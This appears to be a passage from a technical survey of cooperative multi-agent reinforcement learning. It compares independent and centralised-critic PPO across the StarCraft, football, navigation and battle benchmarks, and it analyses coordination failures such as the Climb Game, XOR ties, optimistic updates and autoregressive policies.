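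McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the extra input reduces the variance on average over the policy's actions. This is true with accurate critics and sampled returns, because the average of $Q$ over those actions is $V$. The average reduction is therefore $2\,\text{Var}(V) - \text{Var}(V) = \text{Var}(V)$, which is never negative.

Lowering the average variance of the advantages does not guarantee a lower variance of the gradient, because rare actions move the policy's weights further. If one logit controls the pair's choice and the pair plays 0 with probability 0.8, the extra input lowers the average variance of the advantages but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.026 to 0.039. In the $X + Y$ example, hidden information shifted the value of both actions equally, so subtracting it could only help. Here it changes which action is better, so subtracting it may not help.

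McAlinden and colleagues trained two existing algorithms with PPO and GAE on three tasks, with and without the uncontrolled teammates' histories as input to the critic. Adding the histories never made results worse. In a matching game, it led to a near-optimal policy much sooner. In Stag Hunt, where agents can catch hares alone but need a partner to catch a stag, it significantly improved one algorithm with three of four types of teammate. In a battle of eight marines against nine, it significantly improved the other algorithm with all five types, but made no significant difference to the first. Each critic supplied both the baseline and the bootstrap, so the gains could have come from lower variance, better value estimates or both.

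### Critics that are still learning

The theorems above assume accurate critics, but critics in training are always partly out of date, because they estimate the value of the current policies, which change after every batch. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice of critic in practice as a trade-off between variance in the policy update and error in the critic.

A centralised critic often has an easier learning problem. In the $X + Y$ example, a local critic receives the same input every time, with targets that range from −11 to 11. After 100 samples, its estimate is typically off by about 1. A centralised critic learns a separate value for each $X$ from targets that vary by only ±1, and after 100 samples its estimates are off by about 0.14.

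Centralised action values can also stay valid when teammates change. If agent 2 in the Morning Game goes from choosing milk 50% of the time to 80%, agent 1's local value for cereal rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and its value for pickles falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The joint values 3, 0, 0 and 1 do not change. MAPPO lacks this benefit because its critic estimates $V$, which averages over all the agents' current actions. In this example, $V$ rises from 1 to 1.3 whether the critic is local or centralised.

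The effect of a critic's error depends on whether it enters through the baseline or through the estimate of the next step's value. If a centralised baseline in the $X + Y$ example is typically wrong by 2, the gradient's variance rises from 0 to 1, still far below the 25 with a perfect local baseline. If the critic overestimates the value of the situation that one action leads to by 2, that action's advantage is about 2 too high at $\lambda = 0$, and the policy shifts towards it. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a single mistaken estimate of the next step's value adds only about 0.1. A high $\lambda$ also makes the return noisier, which makes a well-informed baseline more valuable.

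A centralised critic is harder to train with larger teams because the joint history grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, leaving less data per input. Lyu and colleagues also compared critics on different grid sizes in Capture Target, where agents have to catch a moving target at the same moment. When they enlarged the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells, the centralised history critic fell notably further behind the local one. The two performed about the same on most of their other tasks, though the centralised critic's results were less stable in a few navigation tasks. Equal expected gradients would produce similar performance if neither critic's errors were large enough to affect learning.

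In theory, the history-and-state critic has the noisiest signal, but it often did best on the harder tasks. In a predator-and-prey game, it clearly beat critics that received only the state or only the histories, especially late in training. Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task when a simulator can supply the state, and they recommend a local critic when central training is difficult or impossible. Amato notes that state-only critics are often the easiest to train because they don't need a summary of the history. Adding the state to a centralised history critic often makes it easier to train, but the exact reason is unclear.

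## How independent PPO scores on cooperative benchmarks

With accurate critics that receive full histories, IPPO and MAPPO make the same average first update on a batch. A gap between their scores should therefore come from noise, critic errors or tuning. Researchers have measured the gap mostly on simulated battles and navigation tasks. These have no message channel, so the scores are for plain IPPO, not the naive extension.

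### The StarCraft result of 2020 and its reversal

In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Teams range from 2 to 27 agents, and each agent observes only a fixed radius around its unit. Winning often takes tactics such as focus fire, where several units attack one enemy until it dies, or kiting, where a unit keeps its distance from an enemy chasing it. On the 6h_vs_8z map, six hydralisks fight eight zealots, and on the corridor map, six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

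The comparison that revived interest in independent learning covered three of the hardest maps. The table lists its win rates, in percent, next to those that Yu and colleagues later measured.

| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, later study | MAPPO, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |

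The 2020 figures are medians after 10 million environment steps. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO with some tuning for each map and do not state the number of runs. They took the MAPPO column from another group's anonymous benchmarking paper, so the two columns differ in code, networks and tuning as well as in the critic. They also ran a fairer test in their own code, replacing IPPO's local critics with critics that received the full state, and the full-state version did substantially worse on several hard maps. They suggest this is because extra information can hurt learning, as Tan had warned.

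The later study ran both methods in one codebase with six seeds. Yu and colleagues played 32 evaluation games after each training iteration and scored each run by the median of its last ten win rates. With the best critic input, MAPPO's median was identical to IPPO's on 14 of 23 maps and higher on the other nine. On eight of those nine, the gap was at most 3.9 points, slightly more than one game in 32. The gap was larger on 27m_vs_30m, the map with the most agents.

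IPPO also did well against QMIX, a widely used method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values during training through a network with access to the global state. On 6h_vs_8z, IPPO had a win rate of 84.4% and QMIX 9.4%. On 5m_vs_6m, IPPO had 87.5% and QMIX 75.8%. QMIX was level or slightly ahead on a few maps.

Median scores do not show how often runs fail. On 6h_vs_8z, the standard deviation across seeds was 33.3 points for IPPO and 3.7 for MAPPO, so at least one IPPO run must have ended far below the median of 84.4%. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, IPPO had the smaller standard deviation, 19.1 points against 34.0 for MAPPO. Six seeds are too few to say which method is more reliable.

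### Why the result changed

Much of the change is unrelated to the critic's input. IPPO's score rose by 18 points on corridor and 24 on 6h_vs_8z, and fell by 7 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. These differences between two implementations of IPPO are several times larger than the gap between IPPO and MAPPO in the later study. The implementations differ in many ways. On these maps, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues fed the last four observations to a convolutional network and ran 8 games in parallel for 128 steps, which gives about 1,000 environment steps per update. Yu and colleagues collected 3,200 steps per update and normalised the critic's targets.

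Performance also depended on the critic's input. The state that SMAC supplies for training describes every unit's health, weapon cooldown and distance from the centre of the map. It leaves out which agent the critic is evaluating, which actions that agent can take, and how far it is from its allies and enemies. Yu and colleagues compared several inputs for MAPPO's critic in the same code. Joining all the agents' observations together worked poorly, particularly on maps with many agents. The supplied state alone did better but fell short on the harder maps. Combining the state with the agent's own observation worked well throughout.

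This agrees with the 2020 test in which a full-state critic did worse than a local one. The early finding was therefore real, but it applied to a critic with a particular input, not to centralised critics in general. Neither study separates the effect of the input from the effects of the other changes, and the 0% on corridor probably had more than one cause.

Two other results from Yu and colleagues show how easily a ranking can change. Their best critic input removes features duplicated between the state and the agent's observation. When they kept the duplicates, MAPPO's median on 3s5z_vs_3s6z fell from 84.4% to 63.3%, well below IPPO's 82.8%. Training length also matters. On MMM2, another hard map, MAPPO had reached only 51.6% after the smaller number of steps that a competing method used, but 90.6% by the end of training.

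A result labelled "MAPPO" therefore depends on the algorithm, the critic input, the codebase and the tuning budget. A comparison is evidence about centralised critics only if the same group ran both methods in the same code, tuned them equally, and trained them until the learning curves levelled off. Even then, the result applies only to the critic input that the group chose.

### Football, where the two methods are the same

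Google Research Football is a simulated football game. Its "academy" scenarios are short drills in which a team tries to score against scripted opponents. Yu and colleagues trained PPO on six of them with six seeds, for 25 million steps on four scenarios and 50 million on the other two. Every agent received the sum of the individual rewards.

| Scenario | PPO: success | QMIX: success |
|---|---|---|
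| Three attackers against one defender | 88.0% | 8.1% |
| Counter-attack, easy | 87.8% | 16.0% |
| Counter-attack, hard | 77.4% | 3.2% |
| Corner | 65.5% | 16.1% |
| Pass and shoot | 94.9% | 8.1% |
| Run, pass and shoot | 76.8% | 8.1% |

The paper lists the PPO results under MAPPO, but each agent's observation already contains the full state. A centralised critic would get no extra information, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same method here. The scores therefore support independent learning as much as MAPPO, and they are not evidence for centralised critics.

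The football results are relevant to the naive extension in one respect, because these agents are as well informed as agents that broadcast everything they observe. They chose their actions separately and scored in most attempts. However, football does not test whether agents can cope with missing information.

### Newer battle benchmarks

By 2022, the best methods won nearly every game on most SMAC maps, which made them hard to tell apart. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) made the benchmark more varied by randomising unit types and starting positions in every episode and giving each type its own sight and attack range. Teams have 5, 10 or 20 agents from one of the game's three races, and on some maps the enemy has extra units.

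IPPO, MAPPO, QMIX and another value-based method were each trained for 10 million steps with three seeds. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically across the maps. QMIX was generally a little better than MAPPO, and much better on two maps, but MAPPO's win rate was still rising on several maps when training stopped. All the methods won very few games when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. The similar results for IPPO and MAPPO are useful evidence because random starts make memorised play useless, but with only three seeds, moderate differences could have gone undetected.

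*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces a battle simulator in which a designer can control how much each agent observes. Agents have a fan-shaped field of view, so they must turn to find enemies, and an attack hits only units directly in front of the attacker. Terrain can damage, slow or hide units. Lee and colleagues compared IPPO and MAPPO on eight scenarios against scripted opponents, with five seeds and the same training settings for both.

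IPPO did better on three of the eight:

- In crossfire, agents have to use strips of lava to their advantage, and each can observe most of the enemy team.
- In vsrangers, short-range units have to close in on long-range enemies.
- In ambush, two cannons have to hide in bushes and defeat a much stronger unit.

In all three, an agent can decide well from its own observations, so the global state adds little that the critic needs. The designers intended a different outcome in two other scenarios, clover and ribbon, where agents start with fields of view that do not overlap and enemies approach from directions that some agents cannot see. When Lee and colleagues extended training on ribbon to a billion steps, MAPPO's win rate came close to 100%, while IPPO continued to struggle. Among the battle benchmarks, this is the clearest case of IPPO failing to catch up with more training.

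They also measured each critic's accuracy. They sampled 128 situations, played each one out 128 times under the current policy, and compared the average return with the critic's estimate. MAPPO's critic was much more accurate in the scenarios that depended on global information and had little or no advantage in the others. Across the eight scenarios, the method with the smaller error tended to earn the higher return, with a correlation of −0.82 between the difference in error and the difference in return. This fits the idea that a centralised critic helps when it can predict returns that a local critic cannot, but it does not prove that idea, because a team that wins reliably also has returns that are easier to predict.

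MAPPO's critic received the global state, the same kind of input that underperformed on SMAC's harder maps. This may explain some of MAPPO's deficit on the three scenarios.

### A navigation benchmark with a large gap

MAPPO's widest lead over IPPO is in robot navigation. In *CAMAR*, Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025) trained teams of 8 or 32 simulated robots to drive to separate goals without hitting obstacles or each other. The robots move continuously, and each observes only nearby objects and the direction of its own goal. The researchers trained IPPO and MAPPO for 20 million steps with three seeds on each of 12 maps. In some runs, the observations also included sample paths that a standard planning algorithm computed at the start of each episode.

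| Method | Random obstacles: robots that reached their goals | Mazes: robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 41.0% | 21.3% |
| MAPPO | 83.0% | 56.8% |
| IPPO with planned paths | 42.0% | 51.1% |
| MAPPO with planned paths | 82.8% | 55.6% |
| Planner with a simple controller, no learning | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Among the six learning methods without planned paths, MAPPO came first and IPPO second. Pshenitsyn and colleagues attribute MAPPO's lead to its critic, which they say helps the agents plan jointly and share information. But the robots don't use the critic when they act, so the gain must come from better advantage estimates during training.

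Planned paths raised IPPO's success in the mazes from 21.3% to 51.1%, nearly level with MAPPO. The paths come with estimates of the remaining distance, which a robot in a maze cannot work out from its surroundings, so IPPO may have lacked this information. Its policy and critic both received the estimates, so the experiment does not show which of them needed them. Among random obstacles, the paths made almost no difference to either method, so something else must explain the gap between them there.

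Three other facts limit what the results show about independent learning in cooperative tasks. First, most of the reward is individual. Each robot is rewarded for approaching and reaching its own goal and penalised for its own collisions, and the robots share only a bonus for the whole team's success. Second, IPPO was still improving when training stopped, while MAPPO had levelled off after about 3 million steps. Third, centralised critics did not help every algorithm. With DDPG, the method behind Lowe and colleagues' MADDPG, a centralised critic cut success among random obstacles from 33.5% to 4.1%.

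Pshenitsyn and colleagues also built a two-robot task in which a large robot must wait while a small one moves out of a narrow corridor. With a separate policy for each robot, IPPO did better than with a shared one, but MAPPO failed. They blame this failure on the large and varied input to the centralised critic, but that explanation is not very convincing for a team of two.

### Winning without observations

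These scores don't show how a team wins. Ellis and colleagues examined this on the original SMAC by training agents that received only their identity number and the current time step. Such a policy, called open-loop, can learn which action to take at each step but cannot react to anything. The critic still received the usual state during training.

In theory, this can work if every episode starts in the same state and the same joint action always has the same effect, because some best joint policy is then a fixed sequence of actions for each agent. SMAC comes close to meeting these conditions, since the units on each map always start in the same formation and have the same types.

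With MAPPO, the open-loop agents matched ordinary agents on several maps, including 3s5z and 2s3z. They did worse on 27m_vs_30m and 8m_vs_9m but still won many games, and they learned nothing on corridor. Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop agents with QMIX on the maps that the MAPPO agents had not solved, and some of these succeeded. Between them, the two methods solved all but four maps: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m. No open-loop team learned a good policy on any SMACv2 map.

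The four maps include all three from the 2020 comparison, so the dispute was at least about tasks in which agents have to react. In the later study, IPPO's win rates on the four maps ranged from 82.8% to 98.4%, each within 4 points of MAPPO's. These results are much stronger evidence than the many 100% scores on maps that a fixed script can win.

Agents can react to the battle without having to coordinate under partial observability. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent observes something that matters for another agent's choice and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer. SMAC has little of this. Units start close together and can see further than they can shoot, so an agent's own observation contains most of what it needs.

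### Conventions that ignore the observations

Independent learners can also ignore their observations in tasks that seem to require them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Prediction Game to show this. Each of four agents observes two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses its own action and predicts the current actions of the other three. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

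The IPPO agents had separate networks and were trained with ten seeds. Some teams had memory and some did not, and each kind was also trained in a "blind" version that received no observations.

| Team | Score with the partners it trained with | Score after scripted agents replace two partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
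| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams did almost as well as the teams that received observations. A blind network without memory gets the same input at every step, so it can learn only one fixed set of action probabilities. That is enough here because if each agent nearly always plays the same action, its teammates can learn to predict it. Tessera and colleagues also measured low mutual information between observations and actions in the agents that did receive observations, so those agents relied very little on what they observed.

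Such a convention is a good solution to the game as posed, and the agents found it from a shared reward alone. In that sense, the result favours independent learning. But the score doesn't measure whether the agents can infer what their partners will do. When scripted agents that cycled through the actions from a random starting point replaced two of the four agents, every kind of team lost about half its score.

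Tessera and colleagues then trained new teams with the scripted partners from the beginning. No fixed convention can work with a partner whose starting point is random. Agents with memory learned to identify and predict the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. IPPO can therefore learn to use observations and memory when the reward depends on doing so.

The same study also tested MABrax, a set of simulated robots in which different agents control different joints of the same body. Agents without memory did better than agents with it, and blind agents still earned substantial returns on some robots. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned to reason about each other.

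### Diagnostics for 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these properties directly in a larger study, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, with and without memory, using ten seeds and no parameter sharing. The scenarios include the particle worlds, MABrax, Hanabi, two versions of the cooking game Overcooked, and SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC with maps in the style of SMAC and SMACv2. For each scenario, the researchers asked four questions about the trained agents.

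1. Does memory help? Agents with memory have to earn significantly higher returns than agents without it, and their actions have to depend on their memory.
2. Does one agent's private history help to predict another agent's action?
3. Are two agents' actions at the same step linked, beyond what their current observations explain?
4. Does one agent's past help to predict another agent's later actions?

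The table gives the number of scenarios with a positive answer.

| Benchmark | Memory helps | Private history predicts | Same-step link | Link over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
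| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Memory improved returns over using only the current observation in just 16 of the 37 scenarios, although the agents' actions depended on their history to some extent in all 37. This test is the most reliable of the four because it compares the returns of matched runs.

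The SMAX maps passed this test every time. That can be consistent with the success of open-loop play on SMAC, because the simulators differ and memory can help in more than one way. For example, an agent with memory can follow a script just by counting steps.

The second test needs more care. It estimates the conditional mutual information

$$I(h_{i,t}\,;\,a_{j,t} \mid h_{j,t}),$$

which is the extra information that agent $i$'s history gives about agent $j$'s action when agent $j$'s own history is already known. For IPPO and MAPPO teams, the exact value is always zero, because agent $j$'s action depends only on its own history and chance.

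Estimates can be positive because the estimator works from a limited sample and cannot hold a long history exactly fixed. Agent $i$'s history then provides additional, partial information about the situation that agent $j$ is responding to. Tessera and colleagues compare each estimate with one from shuffled actions, but shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its own history, so the comparison does not correct for this problem. The results still seem to reflect differences between the tasks. The test was positive in 1 of 5 layouts of the original Overcooked, which hides nothing from the players, and in 9 of 11 layouts of Overcooked V2, which hides some information by design. A positive result does not show that private information reached the agent that needed it.

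The fourth test avoids this flaw by leaving out agent $j$'s latest observation, through which a teammate's behaviour can influence its action. It still measures association, not causation, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge. The second, third and fourth tests also have low thresholds. An estimate counts as positive if it exceeds the average from shuffled actions, and a scenario passes if any agent passes under any of the four training set-ups. A "no" in the table is therefore more informative than a "yes".

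Even a negative test result describes the trained agents rather than the game. Hanabi has hidden information, but it failed three of the four tests because neither IPPO nor MAPPO learned to use memory well in it.

The particle worlds were the only benchmark to pass every test in every scenario. Their reward structure makes this believable, at least for the speaker-listener task, where the listener can learn its target only from its partner. In that task, memory raised the return by 14.8, and the speaker's past had the strongest measured influence on a partner's later actions. In Reference, memory raised the return by 6.5, but the agents used it little. The partner can repeat the target at every step, so there is little to remember.

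### Which scores are evidence of coordination

A score is evidence of coordination under partial observability if agents must react to what they observe, need information that only a teammate has, and share the reward. Few published scores come from tasks that meet all three conditions.

The best evidence for IPPO is still that it scores about the same as MAPPO on Reference and the speaker-listener task, but both tasks have only two agents, so we can infer little from them about larger teams.

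Results on SMACv2 and the four SMAC maps where open-loop play fails show that IPPO can train teams of 5 to 20 agents to react to changing battles about as well as MAPPO can. These results are weaker evidence about handling hidden information, because each agent observes most of what it needs. The football scores and the results on the easier SMAC maps show that PPO can find effective joint behaviour, but not that the agents can handle missing information. CAMAR has real partial observability, but its rewards are mostly individual.

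On ribbon, all three conditions probably hold, and IPPO did badly. Ellis and colleagues designed another test of this kind, an extension of SMACv2 in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to see an enemy can keep observing it, but each teammate has only a probability $p$ of ever being able to observe that enemy. At $p = 1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps. At $p = 0$, both struggled to reach even modest win rates, and they did hardly better at $p = 0.5$. Ellis and colleagues did not report IPPO's results on this test, and the agents had no message channel. If each agent could broadcast the enemies it observes, the team would recover much of the hidden information, so this would be a good test of the naive extension.

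Anyone who reports a high score on a new task can check part of this with little effort by training a second team whose agents each receive only the time step and an identity number. If that team scores nearly as well, the task does not require agents to use their own observations or each other's.

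## Coordination failures that a centralised critic does not cure

A team can score badly because its learning signals are noisy or because an agent lacks information that a partner has. It can also fail when the signals are exact and nothing is hidden, because the agents' separate updates steadily converge to a poor joint policy.

### The Climb Game

The standard example is the Climb Game, which comes from Claus and Boutilier's 1998 paper *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose A, B or C once, at the same moment, with nothing to observe. Lyu and colleagues use these payoffs for the team:

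| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Average against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A. But both choose at random at the start of training, and agent 1's average payoffs are −19/3 for A, −23/3 for B and 11/3 for C. Agent 2's are −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3. C has the highest average for both, so both learn to play C more often. Each agent's partner then plays A less often, which makes A even less attractive to that agent.

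How often would agent 2 have to play A before A became agent 1's best choice? Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability $p$ and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Agent 1 then earns $11p - 15(1-p)$ on average from A and $5.5(1-p)$ from C. A is better only if

$$26p - 15 > 5.5 - 5.5p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{20.5}{31.5} \approx 0.65.$$

The corresponding threshold for agent 2 is about 61%. Random play gives 33%, and learning moves both agents away from the threshold. If agent 2 played only A and C, 31% would be enough, so most of the barrier comes from the −30 payoff.

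In relative overgeneralisation, also called action shadowing, agents prefer a safe, inferior action because the best one earns little reward while their teammates still act at random. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that policy gradients can suffer from it in games with continuous actions too.

Lyu and colleagues ran the game 50 times per method with actor-critic learners. The agents converged on C and C, for a reward of 5, with both local critics and a centralised critic. A single controller that chose both actions always found the reward of 11.

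In the table, both agents playing C, for a reward of 5, is not an equilibrium. If agent 1 always plays C, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. B becomes better than C for agent 2 once agent 1 plays A and B less than 4% of the time each. By then agent 2 hardly ever plays B, and a policy gradient changes the probability of a rare action very slowly. A long enough run would probably reach 7 and stay there, since neither agent can improve on it by switching alone.

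### What the critic learns and what the agents get

A critic that takes both actions as input easily learns this table, including the 11. The agents still cannot use it, because the policy update averages over the actions the partner played. The rows below show the learning signal agent 1 receives under three methods for playing A against a random partner, along with the averages for A and C.

| Learning signal | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average for A | Average for C |
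|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised action value | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 3.7 |
| Sampled reward minus $V$ (IPPO and MAPPO) | 14.4 | −26.6 | 3.4 | −2.9 | 7.1 |
| COMA's counterfactual advantage | 17.3 | −24.3 | −1.7 | −2.9 | 7.1 |

C leads A by 10 in every row, in line with the theorem about equal expected gradients. As in the Morning Game, IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm here, and both subtract the average reward, −3.4.

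The joint controller escapes because it has a separate probability for each of the nine joint actions, so it can make A-and-A more likely without also making A-and-B more likely. Two separate policies cannot do this, because whenever agent 1 raises its probability of A, the team receives both the 11 and the −30 more often, in proportions that depend on agent 2's policy.

### The same trap in longer tasks

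In a task that lasts many steps, the trap usually takes the form of a joint effort that costs something when only some of the agents join in. Suppose the effort pays $R$ if the partner joins, costs $C$ if it does not, and the safe alternative pays $S$. Joining is better only if the partner joins with probability

$$p > \frac{S + C}{R + C}.$$

A stag hunt has this structure, because the hunters can catch a stag only together and a lone attempt brings a penalty. If a catch gave a reward of 10, a failed attempt −2 and waiting 0, an attempt would be worthwhile only if a partner joined more than one time in six. A partner that moves at random joins much less often, because it must be next to the same stag and also choose to attack it. In an appendix to their StarCraft paper, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested IPPO on a stag hunt with a penalty of −2. It failed to learn to cooperate, as do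 many methods that factor a joint value into individual ones.

Lyu and colleagues found the same thing in Move Box, a grid world in which two agents must push a heavy box together. Delivering it to the near target earns 10 and to the far target 100. Over 20 runs per method, agents with local critics and agents with a centralised history critic both settled for 10. A failed push carries no large penalty here, so the mechanism is probably a little different. Agents that move at random bring the box to the near target far more often than to the far one, and the policies learn to favour the far target only if they reach it at least a tenth as often.

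Agents trained with the critic that received only the state did move the box to the far target, even though this critic is biased in theory. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that bias and noise can occasionally move a team out of a poor solution. A method could not easily rely on this effect, because nothing directs the bias towards the better target. The same kind of critic did not help on their recycling task, where a robot can collect small items alone but a large item needs two robots at the same moment. Each robot observes only its own battery level, and none of the methods learned to collect the large items.

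### Several good plans and none singled out

A team can also fail when no action is risky but several joint plans are equally good. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the simplest case, the XOR game, which is the same as the earlier two-door problem. Each agent has two actions, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise.

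Let agent 1 pick the first action with probability $0.5 + x$ and agent 2 with probability $0.5 + y$. The expected reward is

$$J = 0.5 - 2xy.$$

If the agents have separate networks, random play ($x = y = 0$) is a saddle point. When agent 1 leans slightly towards the first action, agent 2 gains by leaning towards the other, which strengthens agent 1's lean, and the pair settles on one of the two good plans. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policy-gradient learners can reach the optimum this way. If the agents share one network and get the same input, then $x = y$ and the reward is $0.5 - 2x^2$, so the best the team can do is play randomly and earn 0.5.

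The same problem gets worse for larger teams. In the permutation game, $n$ agents choose among $n$ actions and earn 1 only if they all choose differently. A shared policy does best by choosing uniformly, which succeeds with probability $n!/n^n$. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed, or about 9%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned separate policies settled on one of the 24 successful assignments.

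A centralised critic does not fix this failure, because the shared policy cannot express the good plan. The solution is to let the agents differ. Fu and colleagues show this, with three seeds per method, on Bridge, a small grid game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places, so one must step aside.

| Method | Final reward (best possible: −0.48) |
|---|---|
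| Policy gradient, one shared policy | −0.64 |
| Policy gradient, shared policy with an identity number | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate policies | −0.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX, a more flexible relative of QMIX | −1.48 |

QMIX and QPLEX fail in the XOR game for a different reason. They choose each agent's action using that agent's own value estimate, and no pair of individual estimates can represent the game's payoffs.

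The identity number also matters in larger tasks, where a shared policy could in principle tell agents apart by their different observations. On the StarCraft map with five marines against six, the median win rate over six seeds was 89.1% with the number and 35.3% without it. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z it was 84.4% with the number and 42.3% without it, and on MMM2 the number made no real difference. Anyone who runs the naive extension with shared weights should therefore include the number.

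Teams made up of copies of one language model run into the XOR problem. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents given the same observation commit to the same target or workstation because nothing breaks the tie.

Agents with separate policies can still divide work badly, even with a centralised critic. In Lyu and colleagues' Cleaner task, two agents earn rewards for stepping on new cells of a maze with two paths, and the best plan is to take one path each. With a centralised critic, both agents took the longer path. The researchers attribute this to noisier updates, which made splitting up unreliable before the agents had learned to clean their own paths thoroughly.

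### Optimistic updates

The oldest remedy for action shadowing is to make agents discount bad results, because a teammate's exploration probably caused them. In the original Q-learning version, an agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result and never lowers it, which finds the best joint action in a deterministic environment. Hysteretic learning is a softer variant that applies a smaller learning rate to bad results than to good ones. Lenient learners ignore low rewards at first and gradually stop doing so. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) continues this approach with agents that sample several possible next states and learn from the one with the highest value.

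Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, brought the idea to PPO with a change of about one line. Before the policy update, they replace each advantage $\hat{A}$ with

$$\max(\eta \hat{A},\ \hat{A}),$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary MAPPO. At $\eta = 0$, the setting they mainly use, every negative advantage becomes zero, so an agent reinforces what worked and ignores what did not.

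In the Climb Game, the −30 no longer counts. Against a random partner, agent 1's average signal becomes 6.0 for A, 4.6 for B and 7.1 for C, so C still leads, but by 1.1 instead of 10. As the team improves, the baseline rises, and results below it drop out of the signal. Once the average reward reaches 6, only B with B (+1) and A with A (+5) still count. The pair can then move to A if both agents still try it occasionally. Zhao and colleagues report that their method learned the best joint action in matrix games of this kind.

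Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with MAPPO and several others on 19 tasks, drawn mainly from simulated robots with shared bodies and the cooking game Overcooked. It did better than strong baselines on 13 tasks and matched them on the other six. Some of this gain may come from better exploration rather than better coordination, since they note that earlier work with a single agent also found that removing negative advantages improves exploration.

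Optimistic updates can mislead an agent when rewards are random. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 or −20 with equal probability and another always gives 0. The first action averages −5, but with a baseline of 0 and negative advantages removed, its average signal is +5, so the agent learns to choose it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a value of $\eta$ above 0 for tasks with random rewards but leave testing this to future work. Their proof shows that the best policy is a fixed point of the modified update, but not that learning reaches it.

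In the naive extension, each agent modifies only its own advantages, so the agents remain independent learners with no coordination mechanism. The choice of baseline also affects the average update, because cutting off negative values is not a linear operation. The critic's accuracy therefore matters more than in ordinary PPO, where an error in the baseline only adds noise.

### Updating and acting in turn

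HAPPO and HATRPO, two relatives of MAPPO, update the agents one after another. Each agent weights its advantages by how far the agents before it in the order have already changed their policies. This prevents the two heaters from overshooting. If they update in turn, the first moves to 10 kilowatts, the room is already warm enough when the second updates, and the reward is the highest possible.

Sequential updates do not lead a team to the best joint action in the Climb Game. Suppose each agent in turn switches to its best reply. Agent 1 faces a random partner and picks C. Agent 2's best reply to C is B, for a payoff of 6. Agent 1's best reply to B is B, for 7, and neither agent can then gain by switching alone. Every step was an improvement, and 7 beats the 5 they would get if both played C, but the team never reaches 11. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that sequential update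 methods strengthen the guarantee of steady progress but can still converge to a poor joint policy.

It is different if the agents *act* in turn. In an autoregressive policy, agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 chooses with agent 1's action as an input:

$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid a_1).$$

Agent 2 can now learn a separate reply to each of agent 1's actions. Its best replies are A to A, for a payoff of 11, B to B, for 7, and B to C, for 6. Once it has learned these replies, A is agent 1's best opening. But if agent 2 gives the right reply with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly between the two wrong ones, A is agent 1's best choice only when $r$ exceeds about 78%. Agent 1 might have stopped choosing A before then. Training agent 2 on random openings first would avoid this.

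Fu and colleagues trained autoregressive policies with an attention network and a new random order of agents at every step. In the four-player permutation game, the team learned all 24 good assignments and chose among them at random, while independent policies learned only one. On StarCraft, two marines learned to stand still and shoot alternately, so the enemy turned back and forth between them and reached neither. In football, three attackers learned to pass before shooting, while independent policies shot from a distance.

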